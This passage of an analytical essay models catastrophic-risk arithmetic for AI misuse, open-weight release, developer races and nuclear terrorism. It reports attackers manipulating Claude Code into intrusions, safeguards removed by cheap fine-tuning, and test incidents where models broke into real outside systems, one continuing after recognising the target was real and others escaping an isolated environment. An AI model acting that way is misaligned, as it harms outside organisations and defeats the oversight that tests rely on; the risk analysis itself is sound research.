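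At a share of one in ten million, the world's population includes 800 would-be attackers, who would exist without ChatGPT. When the number of ChatGPT users grew twelvefold, the number of would-be attackers among them rose from 10 to 120, but the number in the world presumably stayed about the same. The growth therefore raises the risk only to the extent that ChatGPT helps them.

ChatGPT's users are also only some of the people who use AI. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports about a billion monthly users each for Google's Gemini app and Meta's assistant. Adding these figures to ChatGPT's would count many people more than once.

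Besides the AI model, cybercrime requires much less than starting a pandemic does. An attacker can work from home on an ordinary computer, and the model can carry out much of the attack. Most of the misuse that developers have described in detail involves cybercrime, scams or propaganda, so it shows how criminals use AI but tells us little about who would try to start a pandemic.

### What developers have found

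Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the number of accounts it bans. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The number rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). In that last period, 52,000 users appealed and 1,700 of them won.

These totals cover every kind of violation, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic also analysed a much smaller set of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts with enough detail to study the attackers' techniques, so 832 is not the total number banned for such activity. Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk attackers from high-risk ones, and that how well they coordinate AI systems to do the work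 matters more.

Anthropic attributed the best-known case with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into breaking into other organisations' computers. Anthropic noticed the suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and described it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies, and the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

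Ten months later, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic said that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Its cases from December 2025 to August 2026 include a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, and criminals who broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic thinks AI has removed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals. In its 2025 report of the same title, it described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written with AI.

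OpenAI counts networks instead of accounts, and has reported disrupting more than 40 since February 2024, including some used for scams, cyberattacks and covert propaganda. Some had hardly any effect. OpenAI's June 2026 report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two Chinese propaganda campaigns, and most of the posts it found had drawn little or no response. A Russian campaign that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 had more effect, and probably led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. It ran a fake research institute in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved.

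### Why the cases do not give the share

Dividing these numbers by the number of users does not give an estimate of how many people would cause a catastrophe. Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The 2.14 million bans of 2025 amount to one for every 19 of those customers, and the 832 cyber accounts to one for every 48,000. The dates do not match, and a customer is not the same as an account, but correcting for that would not solve the problem. The first ratio includes people who were banned only because of their location, and the second leaves out every attacker whose case lacked detail.

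The number of attackers a company catches is the true number multiplied by its detection rate, which nobody knows, even inside the company. If it catches 100 attackers, there are 125 in total if it detects 80% of them, or 10,000 if it detects 1%. Anthropic's bans more than doubled between the first and second halves of 2025, which could reflect more users, better detection, stricter rules or more misuse.

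Developers probably miss a good deal of malicious use. OpenAI explains in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) that it began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, which suggests that its own monitoring had not detected the operation first. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI adds that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages, so each company sees only part of the operation. One of the criminals in Anthropic's September report used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so he would have looked like a legitimate business to the AI provider.

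Outside tips could help a company estimate how many attackers it misses. Suppose its own systems find 100 attackers, outside tips point to 50, and ten attackers appear in both groups. The systems have then found a fifth of the attackers known from tips. If they found the same share of all attackers, there are about 500 in total. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both sources tend to find the same careless people, because that inflates the overlap. Developers do not seem to have published such overlaps, though they could do so without revealing how they detect attackers.

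Very rare attackers are also hard to tell apart from other users. A detector that caught 99% of the 120 would-be attackers among ChatGPT's users and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would flag 119 attackers and 1.2 million innocent people, so only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in ten million. A company can therefore ban a million accounts for good reasons and still not know whether it has 12 would-be attackers or 1,200.

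Published cases are also a poor sample because of how they are selected. Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. It found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos-class models, which have extra safeguards. The safeguards may have worked, or attackers using those models may have escaped notice.

### Refused requests and stopped users

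The developer of a supervised service runs the model on its own computers, so it can refuse requests, look for patterns across conversations, ban users and tell the police. Once the developer of an open-weight model releases the parameters, it can do none of this for copies that run elsewhere. It also can't fix flaws in those copies, whereas the developer of a supervised service can change its safeguards for all users at once. Checks outside the AI system remain, so the overall detection rate, d, does not fall to zero, but the developer no longer contributes to it.

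The fraction of dangerous requests that a model refuses is a poor measure of what supervision achieves. Suppose a service receives 10,000 such requests. Harmless, curious people send 9,900, and the model refuses all of these requests. One attacker sends the other 100, and the model refuses half. The refusal rate is 99.5%, but the attacker has received 50 answers.

The measure can also make safeguards look weaker than they are. If an attack needs ten separate answers and the model has a 50% chance of refusing each one, only about one attacker in a thousand gets all ten on the first try. This assumes that the refusals are independent, which is doubtful. Someone who gets past a safeguard once can probably do it again, so some attackers may get almost all the answers and others almost none.

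Unlike a refusal, a ban also stops later requests from the same account. If each dangerous request has a 20% chance of leading to a ban and an attack requires 30 of them, only about one in 800 attackers will finish before being banned. Bans are less effective if attackers can open new accounts, and more than 90% of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so OpenAI presumably knows little about who they are. But even weak monitoring becomes effective when an attack takes many steps and the monitoring system keeps a record of earlier ones.

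A banned attacker may switch to an open-weight model. The number of catastrophes that bans prevent then depends on how much worse that model is and how many attackers switch. Not all attackers do. OpenAI says China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run locally, yet the two campaigns it described in June used ChatGPT, in violation of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI could not say why. Possible reasons include convenience and a better model.

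### Cheaper fine-tuning

Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it. Others can undo this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) examine what happens when fine-tuning becomes cheaper. One method they describe cut the number of parameters to adjust in OpenAI's GPT-3 by a factor of about 10,000, apparently without making the results worse.

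They consider small groups that already want to carry out a chemical attack. Each group attacks if the benefit it sees outweighs the downsides, including the risk of punishment. The net benefit is below zero for most groups and above zero for a few. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change the benefits, but it affects the downsides in two ways. Attackers can use a model as a coach, which reduces their downsides, while governments can use the same technique to monitor or retaliate, which increases them. If the first effect is larger, the whole distribution of net benefits shifts upwards, and groups that were just below zero now attack.

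Chan and colleagues argue that attackers gain more than governments from cheaper AI. Removing a model's safeguards costs very little and requires no rare data. Giving it new dangerous knowledge is harder, because some of that knowledge may not be public or even written down, and they leave open how far attackers could get. They think cheaper AI does little for governments. A government must identify attackers before it can punish them, and it usually lacks sensors in the right places, whereas it can already afford all the AI it needs to process the data.

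They put no numbers on the curve, but the number of attackers depends heavily on its shape. Suppose the net benefit from attacking follows a bell curve across ChatGPT's users, and is above zero for one user in ten million. If the curve shifts up by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), the number of attackers rises from 120 to about 1,600. If better defences cancel four-fifths of the shift, it still rises to about 200. For a common offence that one user in a hundred commits, the full shift would only multiply the number of offenders by 3.4. The increase is larger for rare attacks because a bell curve thins out quickly at its edge, leaving many more people just short of the threshold than beyond it. Nobody has measured the real curve, and if it thins out more slowly, the increase is smaller.

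The argument is weakest in treating governments as the main defenders. In computer security, companies, hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software do much of the defending, and for many of them the price of a good model does matter. They also defend mainly by fixing weaknesses, which they can do without knowing who the attacker is. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could help find such weaknesses, so that total harm might fall even if attacks became more frequent. Their conclusion is more convincing for chemical and biological attacks than for cyberattacks.

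### Four to seven months

The time a dangerous capability stays under supervision depends on how soon an open-weight model matches the best closed ones. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated this lag at about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

Suppose a new closed model makes a kind of attack possible, supervision stops 90% of attackers, and an unsupervised model with the same ability appears months later. If attackers would otherwise be equally active throughout, supervision prevents 30% of the first year's attacks when the lag is four months and 53% when it is seven. Over five years, it prevents only 6% to 11%. Stopping 99% of attackers instead would raise the five-year figures by about one percentage point at most, because most of the attacks come after the lag.

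The delay is therefore useful mainly for preparing. Software companies can find and repair many weaknesses in four months if they get access to the new model first. Developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes far longer.

Releasing a model's parameters lets people use its capabilities without waiting until they can afford to train it themselves, since the developer has already paid for the training. Chan and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that training gets cheaper anyway, so every capability will eventually reach everyone. They calculate that if a model costs $100 million to train and the cost halves every nine months, it takes about twelve and a half years to fall to $1,000. Twelve years might be enough to develop drugs that work against many viruses, but four months is not.

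The lag is an average over many abilities, so it may be longer for a particular dangerous one, especially if developers remove the relevant material from the training data. It would also grow if the companies that now publish their best models stopped doing so. Copying models shortens the lag, and a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI takes action every week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts that try to copy its models, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

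### Only the added harm

Supporters of open release object that much of this does not measure a model's marginal risk, which is the harm people do with it beyond what they could have done with search engines, textbooks and the models already available. They argue that only marginal risk should count against a model, because criminals wrote scams and broke into computers long before chatbots, and would-be poisoners could use a library.

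The principle is sound, and it greatly reduces some alarming totals. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 0.8% without a new model and 1% with it, the model is responsible for 0.2 percentage points, even if every attacker uses it. The trial with 153 novices, in which AI gave no significant advantage over the internet, is the sort of evidence needed to test the argument. OpenAI's case reports also support it to some extent. The company says that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster, and that they do not gain new offensive abilities from its models.

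Speed can also add marginal harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* introduces the cyber cases with the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". If AI lets a criminal attack 50 companies a year instead of five, the 45 extra attacks are added harm, even though each uses an old method.

The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. Once one capable open-weight model is available, the next adds little risk, as its developer can truthfully say. But if ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10%, together they multiply it by 2.6. A company deciding whether to publish one model can reasonably compare it with the previous release, but a government deciding whether to permit such releases in general should compare the whole series with a world that has none of them.

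Counting attackers leaves out the benefits of open release. Chan and colleagues list several, although they worry about the risks. Researchers outside the big companies need access to a model's parameters to study its failures. Volunteers can adapt models to languages that no company would find profitable to serve. Wide access also makes it harder for a few corporations and governments to control a powerful technology. Finally, there is a strong consensus in software engineering that openness is the best way to make systems secure.

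Defenders reduce total harm only if harm per attack falls faster than the number of attacks rises. If open models double the number of attacks, defenders have to halve the average damage per attack just to keep total harm the same. That seems achievable in software, where a single patch can protect millions of computers within days. It is much harder in biology, because a better model does not make people immune to a disease.

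Uncertainty about this balance is a reason to supervise a new capability before releasing it openly. If supervision turns out to be unnecessary, the developer can publish the parameters a year later, and defenders will have lost a year of open access. But if the developer publishes first and supervision turns out to have been necessary, nobody can recall the copies.

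## One AI developer or many

The companies that build AI models are capable actors themselves, and a mistake at one of them could start a catastrophe. The usual worry is that a developer will build a system that outperforms people at most work, fail to give it the intended goals, and lose control of it. This could happen without malice, so the risk is counted in a, the accident probability, and n becomes the number of projects. Some people would prefer a single project, which would make n equal to one.

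### Each project as another draw

If each project independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, five projects together have a 23% chance of causing at least one. Advocates of fewer projects compare each project to a draw from an urn of possible AI systems, some safe and some not. They argue that a safe system may not help much if someone else draws an unsafe one three months later, because destruction is easier than protection. They would make as few draws as possible, inspect each system carefully, and use the safe ones for research that makes later draws safer.

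Opponents reply that one good project might save the rest, for example by finding a reliable way to build safe systems. If each of five projects has a 40% chance of finding one, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 40% for a single project. But there is a 99% chance that at least one of the five fails. The extra projects help only if the successful ones share their method and the others adopt it before they build anything dangerous. A company might prefer to keep such a valuable method to itself.

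The number of companies is also an imperfect measure of the number of draws. A single project that trains five risky systems in a row takes five draws, just as five companies with one system each do. So merging the companies helps only if the merged project trains fewer dangerous systems or takes more care over each one. But its total risk could be as high as 23% before it became worse than the five companies it replaced.

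*AGI in a vulnerable world*, a 2020 post, considers a more extreme case, in which many people can build unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone can build a safe version. AGI is roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. This case resembles Bostrom's cheap atomic bomb, except that the builders may all mean well. Suppose ten more groups become able to build unsafe AGI every year, and each then has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The accumulated risk is 26% if a safe method arrives after two years and 78% if it takes five, because both the number of groups and the time each has been working increase. Merging a few large companies would do little to reduce this risk, since most of the builders would be outside them.

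### Why more rivals may mean less care

Adding projects may also make each one more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between n teams. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' systems have no effect.

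A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s · e to the team, so it gains ε · s · e / μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now has an extra chance ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

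s = μ / (e · n)

If μ is at least e · n, the teams choose complete safety. Teams take less care when they have more rivals, because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by taking risks.

The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with e = 0.5. When μ is 1, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as having the best possible capability instead of the worst. When μ is 4, the range of capabilities is four times as wide, so abandoning them matters less.

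| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams can lower the risk only in the middle row. There, only teams of low capability take risks, and a larger field makes it less likely that one of them wins. This exception is not very reassuring, because with e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two only when μ exceeds about 3.8, and by then the risk has already fallen to about 5%. AI companies now publish test scores and sell access to their models, so they probably know enough about one another to be closest to the bottom row.

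In the model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so there is only one chance of one. If every project's system can cause a disaster, more projects mean more chances of one, and competition can also raise the risk from each project. Five projects with independent risks of 5% each have a combined risk of 23%. If competition doubles each project's risk to 10%, the combined risk rises to 41%.

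Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and reducing the enmity between them. Reducing enmity could matter as much as merging. Suppose five companies merge into two national projects, with μ at 1 and everyone's capability known. The risk drops from 67% to 42% if enmity (e) stays at 0.5. If the two governments are more hostile than the companies were, and e rises to 1, the risk returns to 67%. Nobody has measured e or μ, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

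### The most optimistic developer decides

Even developers who care only about the common good can become more dangerous as their number grows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who could each take an action that affects everyone. Each agent estimates the action's value, with random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful, the aggregate risk formula, with errors of judgement in place of accidents, gives the probability that at least one agent goes ahead.

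Suppose that training a certain AI system has a true value of −1, and that developers' independent estimates of this value follow a bell curve centered on it, with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has a 16% chance of thinking the system worthwhile. It takes only one such developer for the system to be trained, so the probability that somebody trains it is 29% with two developers, 50% with four and 82% with ten, although on average more than eight of the ten judge correctly.

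In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction. He first vowed to tell nobody, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that other scientists did the same. After war broke out, he decided that the danger of a German bomb justified telling colleagues, and his disclosure set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

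Agents can compensate by requiring stronger evidence when others could also act. If the true values of possible actions follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. In the example with four developers, this rule cuts the chance that someone trains the harmful system from 50% to 9%. A beneficial system with a true value of 1 would still have a 94% chance of going ahead.

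The rule works less well for companies that profit from going ahead. If profit adds 0.5 to the value each of the four developers sees, the chance that at least one trains the harmful system rises from 50% to 77%. The number of developers matters less if they make the same mistakes, and they do read much of the same research and use similar tests. If their errors were identical, the chance would stay at 16% no matter how many developers there were.

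Agreements that need everyone's consent have the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic participant can block them. If an industry-wide pause has a true value of 1, each of four developers has a 16% chance of misjudging it as harmful, so there is a 50% chance that at least one refuses. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was among those who pushed back against new regulation, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. The companies' interests may explain such disagreements better than random errors do.

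### The case against a single project

All these arguments are about avoiding one kind of disaster. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds another, the concentration of power. If only one organisation in the West could build the most advanced AI, no competitor would have the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct. Its leaders could more easily make the system secretly loyal to them. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else and would probably work closely with the US government. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take power permanently.

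Rules could require a single project to share its models and accept outside checks, but Forethought doubts that such rules would hold once the project became very powerful. Competing companies have to sell their products to survive, whereas a monopoly shares access only as long as the rules require it.

Forethought also thinks that racing between companies may be less harmful than it seems. Competitors scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell the difference. Regulation could limit the remaining pressure to skimp on safety. The race model omits these effects because it assumes that precautions can only slow a team down. Racing could also continue under a single project, since teams inside it might compete and China might speed up in response.

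It is unclear whether a single project would protect a model's parameters from theft better than several projects would. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so it might face more serious attacks, and sooner. A very large project could even have more weak points than several small ones, because some weak points increase with the number of staff and buildings.

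Suppose thieves have a 50% chance of robbing a single project. If three projects replace it, the thieves have to divide their effort. If that lowers their chance to 33% at each project, they have a 70% chance of robbing at least one. Three projects are safer than one only if the chance at each is below 21%. Strong government security for several companies could help lower that chance, and Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't provide it.

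Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be worse overall, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it is very uncertain. It also puts the chance of an AI catastrophe from misaligned goals below 10%, lower than many others do, and says it has not modelled the trade-off.

A simple example shows how much the trade-off depends on the accident risk. Suppose a single project has a 10% chance of leading to a permanent seizure of power, and five projects together have a 2% chance. Suppose also that each project has the same chance of causing an accident, and that accidents are independent.

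| Accident risk per project | Total risk with one project | Total risk with five projects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 24.2% |

A single project is safer when the accident risk exceeds about 2.1% per project. These inputs are invented, but reasonable people disagree about the accident risk by far more than the gap between 1% and 5%, so two people could agree about everything else and still reach opposite conclusions about centralisation.

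The number of projects may matter less than how they operate. Forethought expects the choice between one project and several to make less difference than whether the chosen arrangement is done well or badly. Several companies could remain but need a central body's approval to train much more capable systems. Alternatively, one project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that adapt and sell them. Either arrangement would reduce the number of developers that could train the most capable systems unsupervised, while keeping more than one seller of advanced AI.

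### One testing firm and four companies

The 23% figure assumes that the five projects fail independently. In 2026, failures at four companies had a common source. Between July and September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that models undergoing security tests had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. All four had used the same testing firm, Irregular.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and they mostly assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google's model entered the systems of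 three companies, one of which had the same name as a fictional target.

If each of four companies had an independent 10% chance of such a failure, the probability would be 1 in 10,000 that all four fail and 34% that at least one does. If the only possible cause were a mistake at a shared supplier, with a 10% chance of affecting all four, both probabilities would be 10%. The shared cause makes four failures a thousand times more likely but makes at least one failure less likely. If the cause is shared, an analyst who treated the four companies' disclosures as independent evidence would therefore overestimate how much risk each additional company adds.

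Irregular argued in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the disclosures concerned one underlying issue in a single test scenario and were "not materially separate incidents". *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) likewise treats them as largely a problem with one supplier. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Anthropic's account supports him, because its three incidents came from three different scenarios that had the unexpected internet connection in common.

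The models also responded differently to the same mistake. One of Anthropic's older models continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while a newer research model stopped. Google said its model stopped in all three of its cases. The supplier's mistake gave every model the opportunity to do harm, but the amount of harm depended partly on how each company had trained its models.

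When AI developers share a supplier, their risks are partly correlated. Suppose the supplier has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake, and each developer's model, if affected, has an independent 50% chance of causing harm. The risk of any harm is then 5% with one developer and 9.4% with four, and it can't exceed 10% however many there are. More developers still add risk, but much less than they would if their failures were fully independent.

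Test runs also can't be counted as if they were independent. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 independent runs would have a 35% chance of producing at least one break-in. But four of the six runs involved the same scenario and the same organisation. Extra runs add more risk when they repeat a faulty scenario than when they repeat a sound one.

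Some of the year's other failures had different causes. In an earlier incident, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hamit describes this as separate from OpenAI's incident with Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned activity by models in its tests but found no harm. None of these events was a catastrophe, so they can't be used to estimate the chance of one directly.

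Merging the four companies would not necessarily have prevented the break-ins, because a single project could have hired the same firm. Having several developers also helped to uncover them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic found its three incidents by 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified the affected developers in late July. Yet the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, so the companies' own monitoring had missed the problem for about three months. The four companies' checks were not fully independent, because all of them trusted the same supplier.

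### Counting developers and models

There seems to be no agreed count of frontier developers in late 2026, partly because there is no standard for how far behind the leader a company can be and still qualify. A narrow count includes four companies, namely Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Adding xAI and the makers of the best open-weight models, which are only a few months behind, would bring the number to roughly ten. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 19% with four developers and 40% with ten, so the choice of definition alone roughly doubles the estimate.

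Forecasts usually count models rather than developers, because governments can set legal thresholds by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and two with more than 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected 165 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2028 (with a 90% range of 103 to 306) and 81 above the higher one (45 to 148).

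To get these figures, they first projected the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They then estimated the share that would go to training released models and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their database covers only notable models, so it probably misses some, especially smaller ones.

The number of models close to the leader grows much less. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that, each year from 2025 to 2028, 14 to 16 models will use at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run up to that point. If systems become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, the number of dangerous models will rise quickly as more developers reach that level. If only the most advanced systems of each year are dangerous, perhaps because society adapts to the older ones, the number will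 stay roughly constant.

The size of the largest training runs also limits how many developers can compete. If the largest run takes half of all the computation used for released models in a year, at most two developers can do a run of that size. If it takes 5%, up to 20 can. Kumar and Manning expected the number of developers at this scale to grow.

Multiplying the risk per model by a forecast number of models would be misleading, because the risks may not be independent. If each model independently carried a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, two models would carry a combined risk of 0.2%, and 81 would carry 7.8%. But one developer may release several models a year, using much the same methods and safety tests for all of them. If four companies made all 81 models, the number of independent risks could be much closer to four than to 81.

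## Two estimates of nuclear terrorism, and how far such numbers can be trusted

The scientists who argued over altered bird flu used the same arithmetic, but their estimates differed by a factor of 40 million. Estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism differ even more. In 2006 Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, calculated a 29% chance of an attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The political scientist John Mueller put terrorists' chance of success at less than one in three billion per attempt. Both multiplied together the chances of completing each step in a series.

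### Two groups and six attempts a decade

*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) starts with the number of groups that have decided to attempt nuclear violence and have some chance of succeeding. Bunn thinks there were probably none until the late 1980s, when Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda began to take shape, and one or two by 2006. In his example, two groups each have a 30% chance per year of seriously trying to get a bomb or the material for one, which gives an average of 0.6 attempts a year, or six a decade.

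He allows four ways of getting the material.

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with help from insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| All routes | 100% | | 20% |

A group that has the material then has a 40% chance of making a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and exploding it. Multiplying 20% by 40% and 70% gives each attempt a 5.6% chance of ending in an attack. With 0.6 attempts a year,

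yearly risk = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 3.4%

and ten such years carry a risk of 29%. Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss is $1.17 trillion per decade.

Bunn calls these inputs plausible and invites readers to substitute their own. The evidence for them is thin. Three to six known attempts in fifteen years would give each of two groups a 10% to 20% chance of trying in a given year, but he chose 30% to allow for undetected attempts. With 10% to 20%, the risk per decade would be 11% to 21%. The International Atomic Energy Agency had documented 18 seizures of stolen bomb material, but apparently none of the known thefts came close to a sale to a real buyer. Bunn grants that his 20% figure for the black market may therefore look too high, though competent thieves with real buyers may be the ones who never get caught.

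An analyst at Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear weapons, called the calculation plausible but would have put the probability ten times lower because the material is so hard to get. That would make the risk about 3% per decade.

### Twenty hurdles

*Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, sets out Mueller's estimate. He divides what most experts consider the most likely route to a terrorist nuclear attack into 20 barriers, such as corrupting insiders, crossing borders, recruiting a team without arousing suspicion and smuggling the bomb to its target. If terrorists have a 50% chance at each barrier, which he regards as heavily biased in their favour, they get past all 20 less than once in a million attempts. If they have a one in three chance at each, which he finds somewhat more realistic, they succeed once in 3.5 billion attempts.

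Small changes in the chance of passing each barrier have an enormous effect on the result, because the calculation multiplies 20 of these chances together. The table combines different values for that chance with Bunn's six attempts per decade.

| Chance of passing each of 20 barriers | Success per attempt | Risk per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 54% |
| 87% | 5.6% | 29% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 7% |
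| 50% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 175,000 |
| 33% | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 580 million |

Mueller's method would give Bunn's answer if terrorists passed each barrier 87% of the time. Bunn and Mueller disagree much less about the number of attempts than about the chance of success. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, terrorists would have to make about 36,000 attempts a year for the risk to reach 29% per decade.

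Nobody has measured the chance of passing any of these barriers. As in Sandberg and Nelson's chain of steps, a few unusually capable groups could also account for most of the danger. Suppose 99 groups in 100 have a 50% chance at each barrier, while the other, helped by good scientists and a corrupt official, has a 90% chance. The average chance of passing all the barriers is then about 1 in 820, more than a thousand times Mueller's one in a million. Bunn's method has the opposite weakness, because his single figure of 40% for making a bomb covers the workshop, the team, the secrecy and months of work. Anyone guessing one number for so much can easily overlook part of it.

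### When the argument itself is wrong

An estimate of one in 3.5 billion is credible only if the argument behind it is even less likely to contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the arguments that a new particle collider could not destroy the Earth. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

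P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

The published estimate is only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose someone is 95% sure that Mueller's argument is sound, and thinks Bunn's figures are about right if it isn't. Their estimate of the risk per decade is then 95% of almost nothing plus 5% of Bunn's 29%, or about 1.5%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the low figure is wrong, as with Fouchier's estimate for his laboratory.

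Ord and his colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. Bunn's article seems to contain a calculation error. He considers a counterterrorism policy that removes 20% of the groups and lowers the remaining groups' chance of success by 40%, and reports that the risk per decade would drop from 29% to 9.4%. But he applies the 40% cut to the yearly risk of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% chance of success per attempt. With the right number, the policy lowers the risk per decade to 15%. The error makes counterterrorism look clearly better than improving security at nuclear sites, which would lower the risk to 14%. On his own assumptions, the two policies are about equally effective.

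Critics make mistakes with these numbers too. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, report that expert estimates of the yearly probability range from one in three billion to more than one in two. But the low figure is Mueller's estimate for a single attempt, and the high one is Graham Allison's, which Bunn lists among forecasts for a whole decade. If both are converted to yearly rates, using Bunn's number of attempts, the high estimate is still nearly 400 million times the low one.

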